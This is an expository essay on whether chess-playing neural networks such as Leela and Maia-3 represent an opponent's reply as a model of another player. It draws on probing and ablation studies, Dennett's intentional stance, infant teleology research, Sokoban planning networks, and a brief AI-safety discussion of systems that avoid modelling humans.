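A player that expects its opponents to think as it does will overlook the same kinds of moves in their play as in its own. The puzzles that T82 gets wrong can therefore help distinguish a minimax reply from the reply of a player like T82. In many of them, T82 prefers a quiet move to a winning sacrifice. According to Sandmann and colleagues, in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move T82 chooses. A minimax calculation with T82's own evaluation would thus usually prefer the correct move to the one T82 plays.

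Researchers could start these puzzles one move earlier, so that the winning sacrifice becomes the opponent's reply. They would keep the cases in which T82's top-ranked move allows the sacrifice, then use a probe trained on other positions to decode the reply from T82's activations. If the probe decoded the sacrifice, the activations would contain information about a strong reply that T82 would not play itself. If it decoded the quiet move, the represented reply would be that of a player with T82's weaknesses.

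The positions need careful selection, because a network that detected the sacrifice would often reject the first move that allows it. Keeping only the positions where T82 still plays that move would favour those where it missed the sacrifice. One remedy would be to include positions in which every first move allows some strong sacrifice. The puzzles from the original look-ahead study cannot be used to answer the question, because in all of them the best reply is also the reply T82 would play.

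### Networks that imitate players of a given rating

The Maia networks learn to imitate human play, including its mistakes, from human games rather than self-play. In one forward pass, Maia-3, the network Litman studied, gives a probability to each of 4,352 possible moves and estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. It plays from the move probabilities, without search.

Maia-3 represents a rating *k* as a mixture of two learned lists of 128 numbers, one for weak play and one for strong play:

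e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A rating of 700 gives a mixture of 86% weak and 14% strong, and a rating of 2500 gives equal parts. Researchers can therefore ask how a 700-rated player and a 2500-rated player would each move in the same position. They can't do this with T82, which has no input for a player's rating.

A program could use such a network to estimate q. After trying move A on the board, it would give Maia-3 the resulting position and the opponent's rating, and read the probability of the refutation. If that probability were 0.6 for a 1200-rated opponent and 0.9 for a 2200-rated one, A would be worth 3 against the first and 0 against the second. The program should then play A only against the weaker opponent. This would be opponent modelling in the full sense, but it takes a second forward pass, with the opponent to move. The pass that chooses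 the first move would not have to contain any information about the reply.

The fact that Maia-3 plays A at a low rating and B at a high one also doesn't show that it models its opponent. Weak players often choose a move like A because they haven't seen the refutation themselves, and a network can imitate this mistake without estimating what the opponent will see. Strong players sometimes choose the same move as a trap, which does depend on a belief that a weak opponent will miss the refutation.

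### How a higher rating changes the computation

Litman's study used a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and eight layers, each with 16 attention heads. Litman focused on forks that attack the king and queen at once, and collected 500 forks by each of the pawn, bishop, knight and rook from Lichess games. The opponent has to deal with the attack on the king, so the player can usually take the queen on the third move. The value of a fork therefore depends on the reply, as does the value of the knight sacrifice on g6, but a network can also recognise a fork from the placement of the pieces alone.

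For each position, Litman measured how much the score of the forking move changed without each of the 128 heads, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. This makes 2,432 removals per position. The *causal center of mass* summarises the results as an average layer, in which each head counts in proportion to its effect:

center of mass = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

Suppose a head in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6 and one in layer 5 changes it by 0.2. The center of mass is (1.2 + 1.0) / 0.8 = 2.75. If the effect of the second head grows to 0.6, the center of mass moves to 3.5, even though the first head's effect has not changed.

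The main results come from positions in which the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating, so that each measurement concerned a move the network would actually play:

| Forking piece | Positions | Shift of the center of mass from 700 to 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 layers deeper |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 layers deeper |
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 layers deeper |
| Rook | 238 | 0.52 layers deeper |

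The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.04 layers. The center of mass moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces. Shuffling the ratings within each position 1,000 times did not produce shifts of this size. Much of the change happens among weak players. The three steps from 700 to 1000 account for 41% of the total shift for bishops, 48% for knights and rooks, and 62% for pawns.

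The knight-fork results suggest how this happens. A head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount at every rating, while one head in layer 5 and one in layer 7 become four to eight times as influential as the rating rises. At 2500, these two account for 30% of the total effect of all heads. On a board that Litman inspected, the layer 5 head connected valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could fork them. Maia-3 therefore seems to add specialised calculations at higher ratings while keeping the simpler ones.

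Greater confidence in strong moves does not explain the shift. As the rating rises, the best alternative to the fork falls in probability from 13–15% to 6–9%, yet its center of mass still moves 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper. Blunders that leave a piece to be captured also move 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. Using a logit lens, Litman found that forks reach 75% of their final score later in the network at higher ratings.

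### Deeper layers and longer lines

It would be natural to interpret the shift as a sign that Maia-3 looks further ahead when it imitates stronger players. Litman notes that human experts do plan further ahead than weaker players. But a later layer is not a later move, and another part of the study gives little support to this interpretation. Litman took ready-made Lichess puzzles and measured how much further the solution's center of mass shifted than that of the best other move in the same position:

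| Type of puzzle | Extra shift |
|---|---|
| Mate in one | 0.15 layers |
| Mate in two | 0.10 layers |
| Mate in three | 0.12 layers |
| Long solution without mate | 0.10 layers |
| Sacrifice | 0.01 layers |

The extra shift does not grow with the length of the mate, as would be expected if the deeper heads were needed to work out longer lines, and the confidence intervals for the three lengths overlap. The result for sacrifices is no different from zero, even though their success depends especially on how the opponent replies. Maia-3 could still look ahead using the same layers at every rating. The study measures how the contributions of the attention heads change, not what information they carry about later moves.

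### Whose move Maia-3 predicts

Maia-3's policy output predicts only the move of the side to play. Litman measured how the scores of those moves changed and did not probe for the opponent's reply, so the study gives no evidence that Maia-3 represents the reply in the same forward pass. It might, since human players often choose a move with a particular reply in mind. But training rewards the network only for predicting the move the player made, and recognizing familiar patterns may often be enough for that.

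An experiment could combine Litman's method with Cruz's T82 probes. Researchers would choose positions in which weak and strong players make the same first move but usually face different replies. They would then raise the rating while keeping the board fixed, and check whether the decoded reply changes from the weak players' choice to the strong players'. If it did, the network would represent more than the best reply on the board. However, Lichess usually pairs players of similar strength, so a player's rating also helps predict the opponent's. The network could have learned which replies usually follow at each level without representing the two players separately.

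A network that received a separate rating for each side would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could change only the opponent's rating and look for a change in the decoded reply, and then in the network's own move. In the earlier example, the network should become more likely to play A as the opponent gets weaker. Tian and Zhu's Go network comes close to this design, because it receives the opponent's rank and has a separate output for the reply. With that network, researchers could change the rank and read the predicted reply without a probe.

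## Whether a predicted reply is a model of another player

Even if researchers could read the opponent's reply from T82's activations and show that its choice of move depends on that information, they would not know whether T82 had a simple model of another player or had just worked out one more consequence of its own move. No one appears to have argued this question directly for chess networks. The arguments for both answers have to come from philosophy, developmental psychology and studies of a puzzle game, and applying that work to T82 is an inference that its authors do not make.

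### Predicting a move from a goal

The case for a model of another player can start from a chess example in *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971). Someone playing against a chess computer wants to predict its next move. They could follow the program step by step (the *design stance*) or trace the physical processes in the machine (the *physical stance*), but neither is practical against a good program. It works better to ask which move would be best, given the rules and goals of chess, and assume the computer will play it. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*.

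In this stance, the predictor assumes that the computer has certain information and goals. Dennett considers it a small step to call the information beliefs and the goals desires. He doesn't claim that the computer really has beliefs or desires, only that ascribing them to it helps to predict what it will do. The predictions are the same whichever words one uses.

Applied to T82, the argument would be:

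1. One can often predict an opponent's reply by asking which move best serves the opponent's goal.
2. Anyone who predicts the reply this way is treating the opponent as something with goals and information.
3. T82 arrives at the reply this way.
4. T82 therefore treats the opponent as something with goals and information, which is a simple form of modelling another player.

The argument is weakest in its claim about how T82 arrives at the reply, because the probes show at most that its activations contain the reply. A network could predict the reply from a learned pattern, such as pawns usually recapturing on g6. That would be what Dennett calls a design-stance prediction. His example is "strike the match and it will light", which relies on how matches normally work and not on attributing a goal to the match.

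Dennett also distinguishes having information from merely storing it. Someone who owns an encyclopedia in a language they can't read has its information in one sense, but not in the sense that helps explain their actions. By this standard, T82 has information about the reply only if it uses that information. A successful probe doesn't show that it does, and the patching experiments give no clear sign of it.

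### Infants and the jumping circle

Predicting an agent's action from its goal may not require any idea of the agent's beliefs. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) describe an experiment in which infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the rectangle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight to the large one. Longer looking suggests surprise, so the infants apparently expected a direct route they had never seen the circle take.

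Csibra and Gergely explain this by a *teleological stance*, which relates an action, a goal and the physical constraints of the situation. The infant expects the circle to reach the goal by the most reasonable action the constraints allow. In this explanation, the infant uses only its own representation of the scene and the outcome, and attributes no beliefs or desires to the circle. To explain the action by beliefs and desires, it would also have to treat the outcome as something the circle wants and the constraints as things the circle believes.

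A minimax reply fits the teleological stance well. The reply is the action, a good result for the opponent is the goal, and the board and rules are the constraints. T82 could therefore represent the reply as a goal-directed choice without representing any beliefs. This intermediate answer is the most plausible version of the claim that a predicted reply is an early form of modelling another player.

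It is less clear whether the word "early" fits. Csibra and Gergely propose that children come to explain actions in terms of beliefs by extending the teleological stance, but they concede that their experiments cannot rule out that infants already attribute desires. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) again describes the one-year-old's system as non-mentalistic, but the later *Teleological understanding of actions* (Csibra and Gergely) cites evidence that infants can attribute beliefs at seven months. Even if children do start with the teleological stance and attribute beliefs later, T82 has no comparable path of development, because its training never rewards it for attributing beliefs.

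In the same later chapter, Csibra and Gergely suggest that people may not outgrow the teleological stance. They think that adults, too, usually predict actions without considering mental states, and consider them only when they have reason to think the other person's beliefs differ from reality. If they are right, a chess player who expects the best reply may, like the infants, be predicting an action without considering mental states.

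### The reply as a fact about the board

The opposing argument starts from what is special about chess:

1. Both players see the whole board, so neither can be wrong about where the pieces are.
2. The position and the rules determine which reply is best.
3. T82 can therefore represent the best reply without representing anything about the opponent.
4. Other networks form similar representations of future moves in a game that has no opponent.
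5. A represented reply is therefore probably just part of the structure of the game.

The first premise removes the usual reason for tracking someone else's beliefs. According to Csibra and Gergely, the teleological stance fails when someone acts on a false belief, because the action makes no sense given the real situation. A chess player cannot make the kind of mistake a card player makes when betting on a hand that has already lost.

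A chess player can see every piece, which rules out false beliefs about the current position, but can still be ignorant or mistaken about what follows from it. Dennett points out that ascribing beliefs to something yields predictions only if one also assumes that it believes what follows from those beliefs. A chess player who believed everything that follows from the position and the rules would never make a mistake. Real players make mistakes, so two players can agree about the position and disagree about its consequences.

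The second premise also needs a qualification. "Best" means best for winning, so the best reply depends on the opponent's aim as well as the position. In ordinary chess, that aim is always the opposite of the player's, which is why minimax needs only the player's own evaluation. A network trained only on ordinary chess could build the opponent's aim into its calculations without any separate part representing it. The argument assumes an answer to the empirical question of whether T82 has done this.

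### Plans in a game without an opponent

The evidence that look-ahead does not require an opponent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. Nothing moves unless the player moves it. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. The network has three convolutional layers, runs them three times before each move, and keeps some activations from one move to the next. The researchers trained one probe to predict, for each square, from which direction the player would next enter it, and another to predict in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict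 "never". The probes used only the 32 activations at that square and did far better than probes given the raw board.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They built puzzles with a short and a long solution. The network normally takes the short one. To steer it to the long one, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as successful only if the network went on to solve the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also tried directions from probes with random weights.

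| Layer | Player's route changed | With random probe | Box's route changed | With random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each test used 200 puzzles, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. Most random baselines varied widely across the five probes. Even so, this is stronger evidence than exists for T82, because Jenner did not show that changing Leela's representation of a future move led it to choose a different present move that suited the new future move.

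*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar representations in a network with the same design, tested on harder puzzles. A probe predicted the directions of box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the represented direction of a box changed the network's action to match in 49.3% of cases on average, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of cases. For the player's own direction, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. The network's plan thus seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go.

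In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced how the network builds such a plan. They found that individual *channels*, grids with one activation per square, correspond to moves in a particular direction. When they erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the rate of solved puzzles fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels reduced the rate by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

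The network extends a path gradually, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along the path and erase it so that another can replace it. When two paths compete for the same box, the direction with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues describe parts of this as a learned *transition model*, a representation of how each action changes the situation. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. Their later account includes competition between paths, but the network still seems to resolve it without comparing explicit values for complete plans.

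Unlike T82, this network has several rounds of calculation and a memory. Bush and colleagues also trained a network with neither, made of 24 blocks that run once. Probes for the boxes' moves improved up to about block 10, and probes for the player's moves up to about block 16. The results are preliminary, but they make it less likely that such plans depend on memory.

### Walls and replies

The Sokoban studies clearly support the premise that networks can represent future moves where no opponent exists. If T82 represents the rook's later move to h4, that alone is no reason to credit it with a model of another player. But the premise is not enough for the argument, because a Sokoban plan contains only the player's own moves and their effects on the boxes. The studies therefore do not show what a network does when it has to represent someone else's choice.

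T82 might take a reply into account without representing a choice. In Sokoban, a wall at the end of a path sends a negative signal back to the start of the path. A strong defence in chess could lower the score of the first move in the same way. T82 would then avoid moves that have a good answer without selecting the answer that the opponent will give.

Modeling an opponent's choice requires a competition between replies in which the one worst for the player wins, which Sokoban does not require. Researchers could look for this competition in T82, perhaps by weakening the representation of the best reply and checking whether that of the next-best reply becomes stronger. If the network represented replies independently, like separate walls in Sokoban, weakening one should leave the others unchanged. No published study of a chess network has tested this.

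Bush and colleagues came closer to studying an opponent with Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase the player. The ghosts move by a standard algorithm for finding short paths, but flee for a while after the player eats a special pill. The researchers found signs that the network represents the squares it will visit over the next 16 steps, but they probed only for the player's path, not the ghosts'.

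A probe for the ghosts would be a good next experiment because a ghost resembles the circle in the infant study. It has a goal, and the walls determine the most direct way to reach it. Researchers could add or remove a wall and check whether the ghost's decoded path changes to the new shortest route. They could also use the pill to reverse the ghost's goal without changing the maze. A positive result would need careful interpretation because ghosts also change color when they flee, so a network could learn a separate rule for each color.

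### One position and three opponents

Three thought experiments help to separate the possible meanings of a predicted reply. Suppose that a certain 1st move allows these replies, with invented values:

| Reply | Player's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Quiet defence | 20% |
| Recapture | 90% |
| King walks into mate | 100% |

The player might face one of three opponents:

- **An indifferent mechanism** always selects the reply that is worst for the player. It plays the quiet defence.
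- **An opponent with a blind spot** wants to win but never notices quiet moves. This opponent recaptures, which is the better of the two replies they consider.
- **A helpful opponent** is solving a *helpmate*, a type of composed problem in which the two sides cooperate so that one can checkmate the other. This opponent walks into mate.

The board is the same in each case, so a representation that depends on the board alone must give the same reply. Suppose a network received a signal that told it which opponent it faced, and had enough training to use this signal as far as its type of representation allows. A probe should then find:

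| Opponent | If the network represents a fact about the board | If it represents a choice made for a goal | If it also represents what the opponent notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent mechanism | Quiet defence | Quiet defence | Quiet defence |
| Blind spot | Quiet defence | Quiet defence | Recapture |
| Helpful | Quiet defence | Walk into mate | Walk into mate |

#### The indifferent mechanism

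A computer with a table of perfect play already behaves much like this opponent in endings with few pieces. Dennett would accept that a representation could be a model of another player even if it worked equally well for a mechanism. His original example is a machine, and he holds that adopting the intentional stance towards it is a practical decision that does not depend on what the machine is made of or whether it is conscious. Csibra and Gergely likewise report that infants attribute goals to boxes, balls and shapes on a screen.

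Every account predicts the same decoded reply, so no experiment on the network with this opponent could distinguish between them. The disagreement is over whether something that reliably selects good moves counts as a player. T82's training favoured learning the replies of a program like itself, so anyone who holds that a mechanism cannot be a player has already ruled out, before examining the network, that T82 models another player.

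#### The opponent with a blind spot

A blind spot is the closest thing in chess to a false belief, because the opponent's reply makes sense only given what they have noticed, which differs from what is on the board. Dennett discusses such cases. He says that to predict the computer's move, he might have to ask whether it has information about his inability to see four moves ahead. He also describes first assuming that an opponent is rational, then lowering that estimate of their rationality when they reveal flaws.

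This gives some support to the idea that predicting the best reply is an early form of opponent modeling. If a network first predicts the best (minimax) reply and then corrects it for a particular opponent's weaknesses, that reply is the starting point of the fuller model. To test this, researchers could give T82 an input about the opponent, train it further against flawed opponents, and check whether its new predictions depend on the parts of the network that previously represented the reply. If they depended on different parts instead, the idea would be less convincing.

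Correct predictions alone would not show that a network models its opponent as another player, because it could learn the opponent's habits without representing what they notice. Suppose an opponent overlooks long bishop moves, and in the training games this only ever leads them to leave pieces where a distant bishop can take them. The test could then use positions where a distant bishop threatens mate. A network that represented the blind spot could predict that the opponent will ignore the threat, while one that had learned only the habit would have no basis for predicting this.

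Nobody appears to have run this test on a chess network. Tian and Zhu's Go network would be a convenient starting point because it already takes the opponent's rank as input, but a rank does not identify a player's particular weaknesses.

#### The helpful opponent

In a helpmate, the pieces move as usual and only the opponent's goal changes. If T82 represented the reply as a choice made for a goal, and represented that goal separately, it might adapt to helpmates with small changes in a few places. If it had instead built the goal into thousands of separate patterns, it would have to relearn most of them.

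The critic who tested Leela on composed problems suggested training it further on helpmates to test whether it had learned a general look-ahead algorithm. He reasoned that such an algorithm should adapt well, while stored patterns would be useless for the new task. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a network trained from scratch, but thought this would mostly come from something closer to pattern recognition. The critic expected the result to be hard to interpret, and neither of them reported running the experiment.

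The network's learning speed would reveal little about how it represents the opponent, because knowing how pieces move and what mate looks like would help in any case. Seeing which parts of the network change would be more informative. Researchers could also train it on both tasks, with a signal for whether the opponent cooperates, and then switch that signal while keeping the board fixed. If the decoded reply changed from the quiet defence to the move that allows mate, and the preferred first move changed to match, the network's representation of the reply would depend on the opponent's aim.

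The positions would have to offer a real choice. In the example with the rook on h4, Black's only legal reply is to take the knight, so even an opponent trying to lose would play it. Positions in which the most helpful reply is also the most obvious one would also be unsuitable, because a network that only predicted recaptures would appear to model a cooperative opponent.

### How people anticipate a reply

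Anticipating an opponent's reply does not necessarily take a separate model of the opponent, even if people reason about minds when they do it. Several researchers describe chess as reasoning about another player's reasoning. In a worked example in *The neural circuitry of expertise*, Black chooses between moving a knight to f6 and a pawn to d6. Black has to consider how White will reply, which depends on how White evaluates Black's next move, and so on. The description is accurate, but a minimax program handles the same nesting with a single evaluation and a change of sign at every turn.

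In *The Neural Correlates of Theory of Mind and their Role during Empathy* (2017), Powell, Grossi and colleagues scanned 12 healthy men who were novice chess players. They compared brain activity during chess, empathy tasks, and tasks involving *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others think or want, and found that the activity partly overlapped. *Secret of the Masters*, a study of perspective taking in young chess players, cites this work as showing that the right temporoparietal junction was active when players considered their opponent's possible reasoning. This region seems to be important for distinguishing oneself from others.

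Twelve male novices are a small and narrow sample, and stronger players may rely more on familiar patterns. The overlap is also ambiguous, because one brain region can contribute to several tasks. A region that helps to distinguish self from other might be active simply because a player has to track which pieces belong to whom. Powell and colleagues also start from the premise that chess requires a high level of theory of mind, so their study was not designed to test whether someone could play without it.

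In *What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind in a Strategic Game*, Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues (2012) tracked people's eye movements during a two-player game that required reasoning about the opponent's decisions. They wanted to distinguish reasoning backward from the last decision, as minimax does, from reasoning forward from the first. Only backward reasoning is optimal, because it works out the best outcome of each later decision before considering the earlier ones. Meijering and colleagues argue that people nevertheless prefer to reason forward, because this resembles everyday reasoning about causes and effects.

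*Eye Movements in Strategic Choice* summarises earlier research on a three-round bargaining game. Those researchers recorded which information players looked up and concluded that untrained players do not work backward from the end.

These findings suggest that human anticipation differs from minimax in more than speed. They do not show that people reason about minds instead, since someone may work forward because it is easier to remember. The games also differ from chess. In bargaining, both sides can lose if they fail to agree, so a player has to consider separately what the other side wants, whereas in chess the opponent always wants the opposite of what the player wants.

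Even clear evidence that people use theory of mind in chess would give us little reason to think that T82 does. People learn to reason about others long before they learn chess, and they play opponents whose weaknesses are worth knowing. T82 learned only chess, from games played by a program much like itself.

### Systems that do not model people

The question also bears on a proposal in AI safety. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives reasons for caution about designs for artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that use *human models*. These include models that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences and observed behaviour, and attempts to model or imitate other aspects of human thought and behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant want researchers to put more effort into approaches that work without human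 models, alongside those that rely on them, and they acknowledge that avoiding such models seems difficult.

One argument for avoiding models of humans is that a system that has learned very little about people is less likely to manipulate them. One objection is that people who supervise a system inevitably teach it something about themselves, so a strict ban on human models would also rule out much of the human oversight that could make the system safer. Another objection is that a system without human models would be much less useful.

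Maia-3 is a human model by Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, because it imitates human play. T82 learned from games played by programs, so it is not a human model even if its predicted reply counts as a model of another player, since that player would be a program. The chess question therefore bears on a different part of the proposal, namely whether withholding data about people is enough to keep a system from learning to model them.

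If self-play taught a network a general way to predict choices from goals, the network would have part of what it needs to model a person, even if its developer had removed all human data from training. It would lack information about what people want and what they overlook, but might need relatively little data to learn it. If the network had instead learned facts about chess positions, with the opponent's aim built into every pattern, much less of what it learned would help it model people.

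The helpmate experiment tests transfer from one aim to another on the same board. This is a much smaller step than applying what a network learned about chess opponents to people, so a network that failed this test would be unlikely to do that. The blind-spot experiment is closer to the concern about manipulation. A network that represents what its opponent fails to notice could choose a move that loses against the best reply, because it predicts that this opponent will miss that reply.
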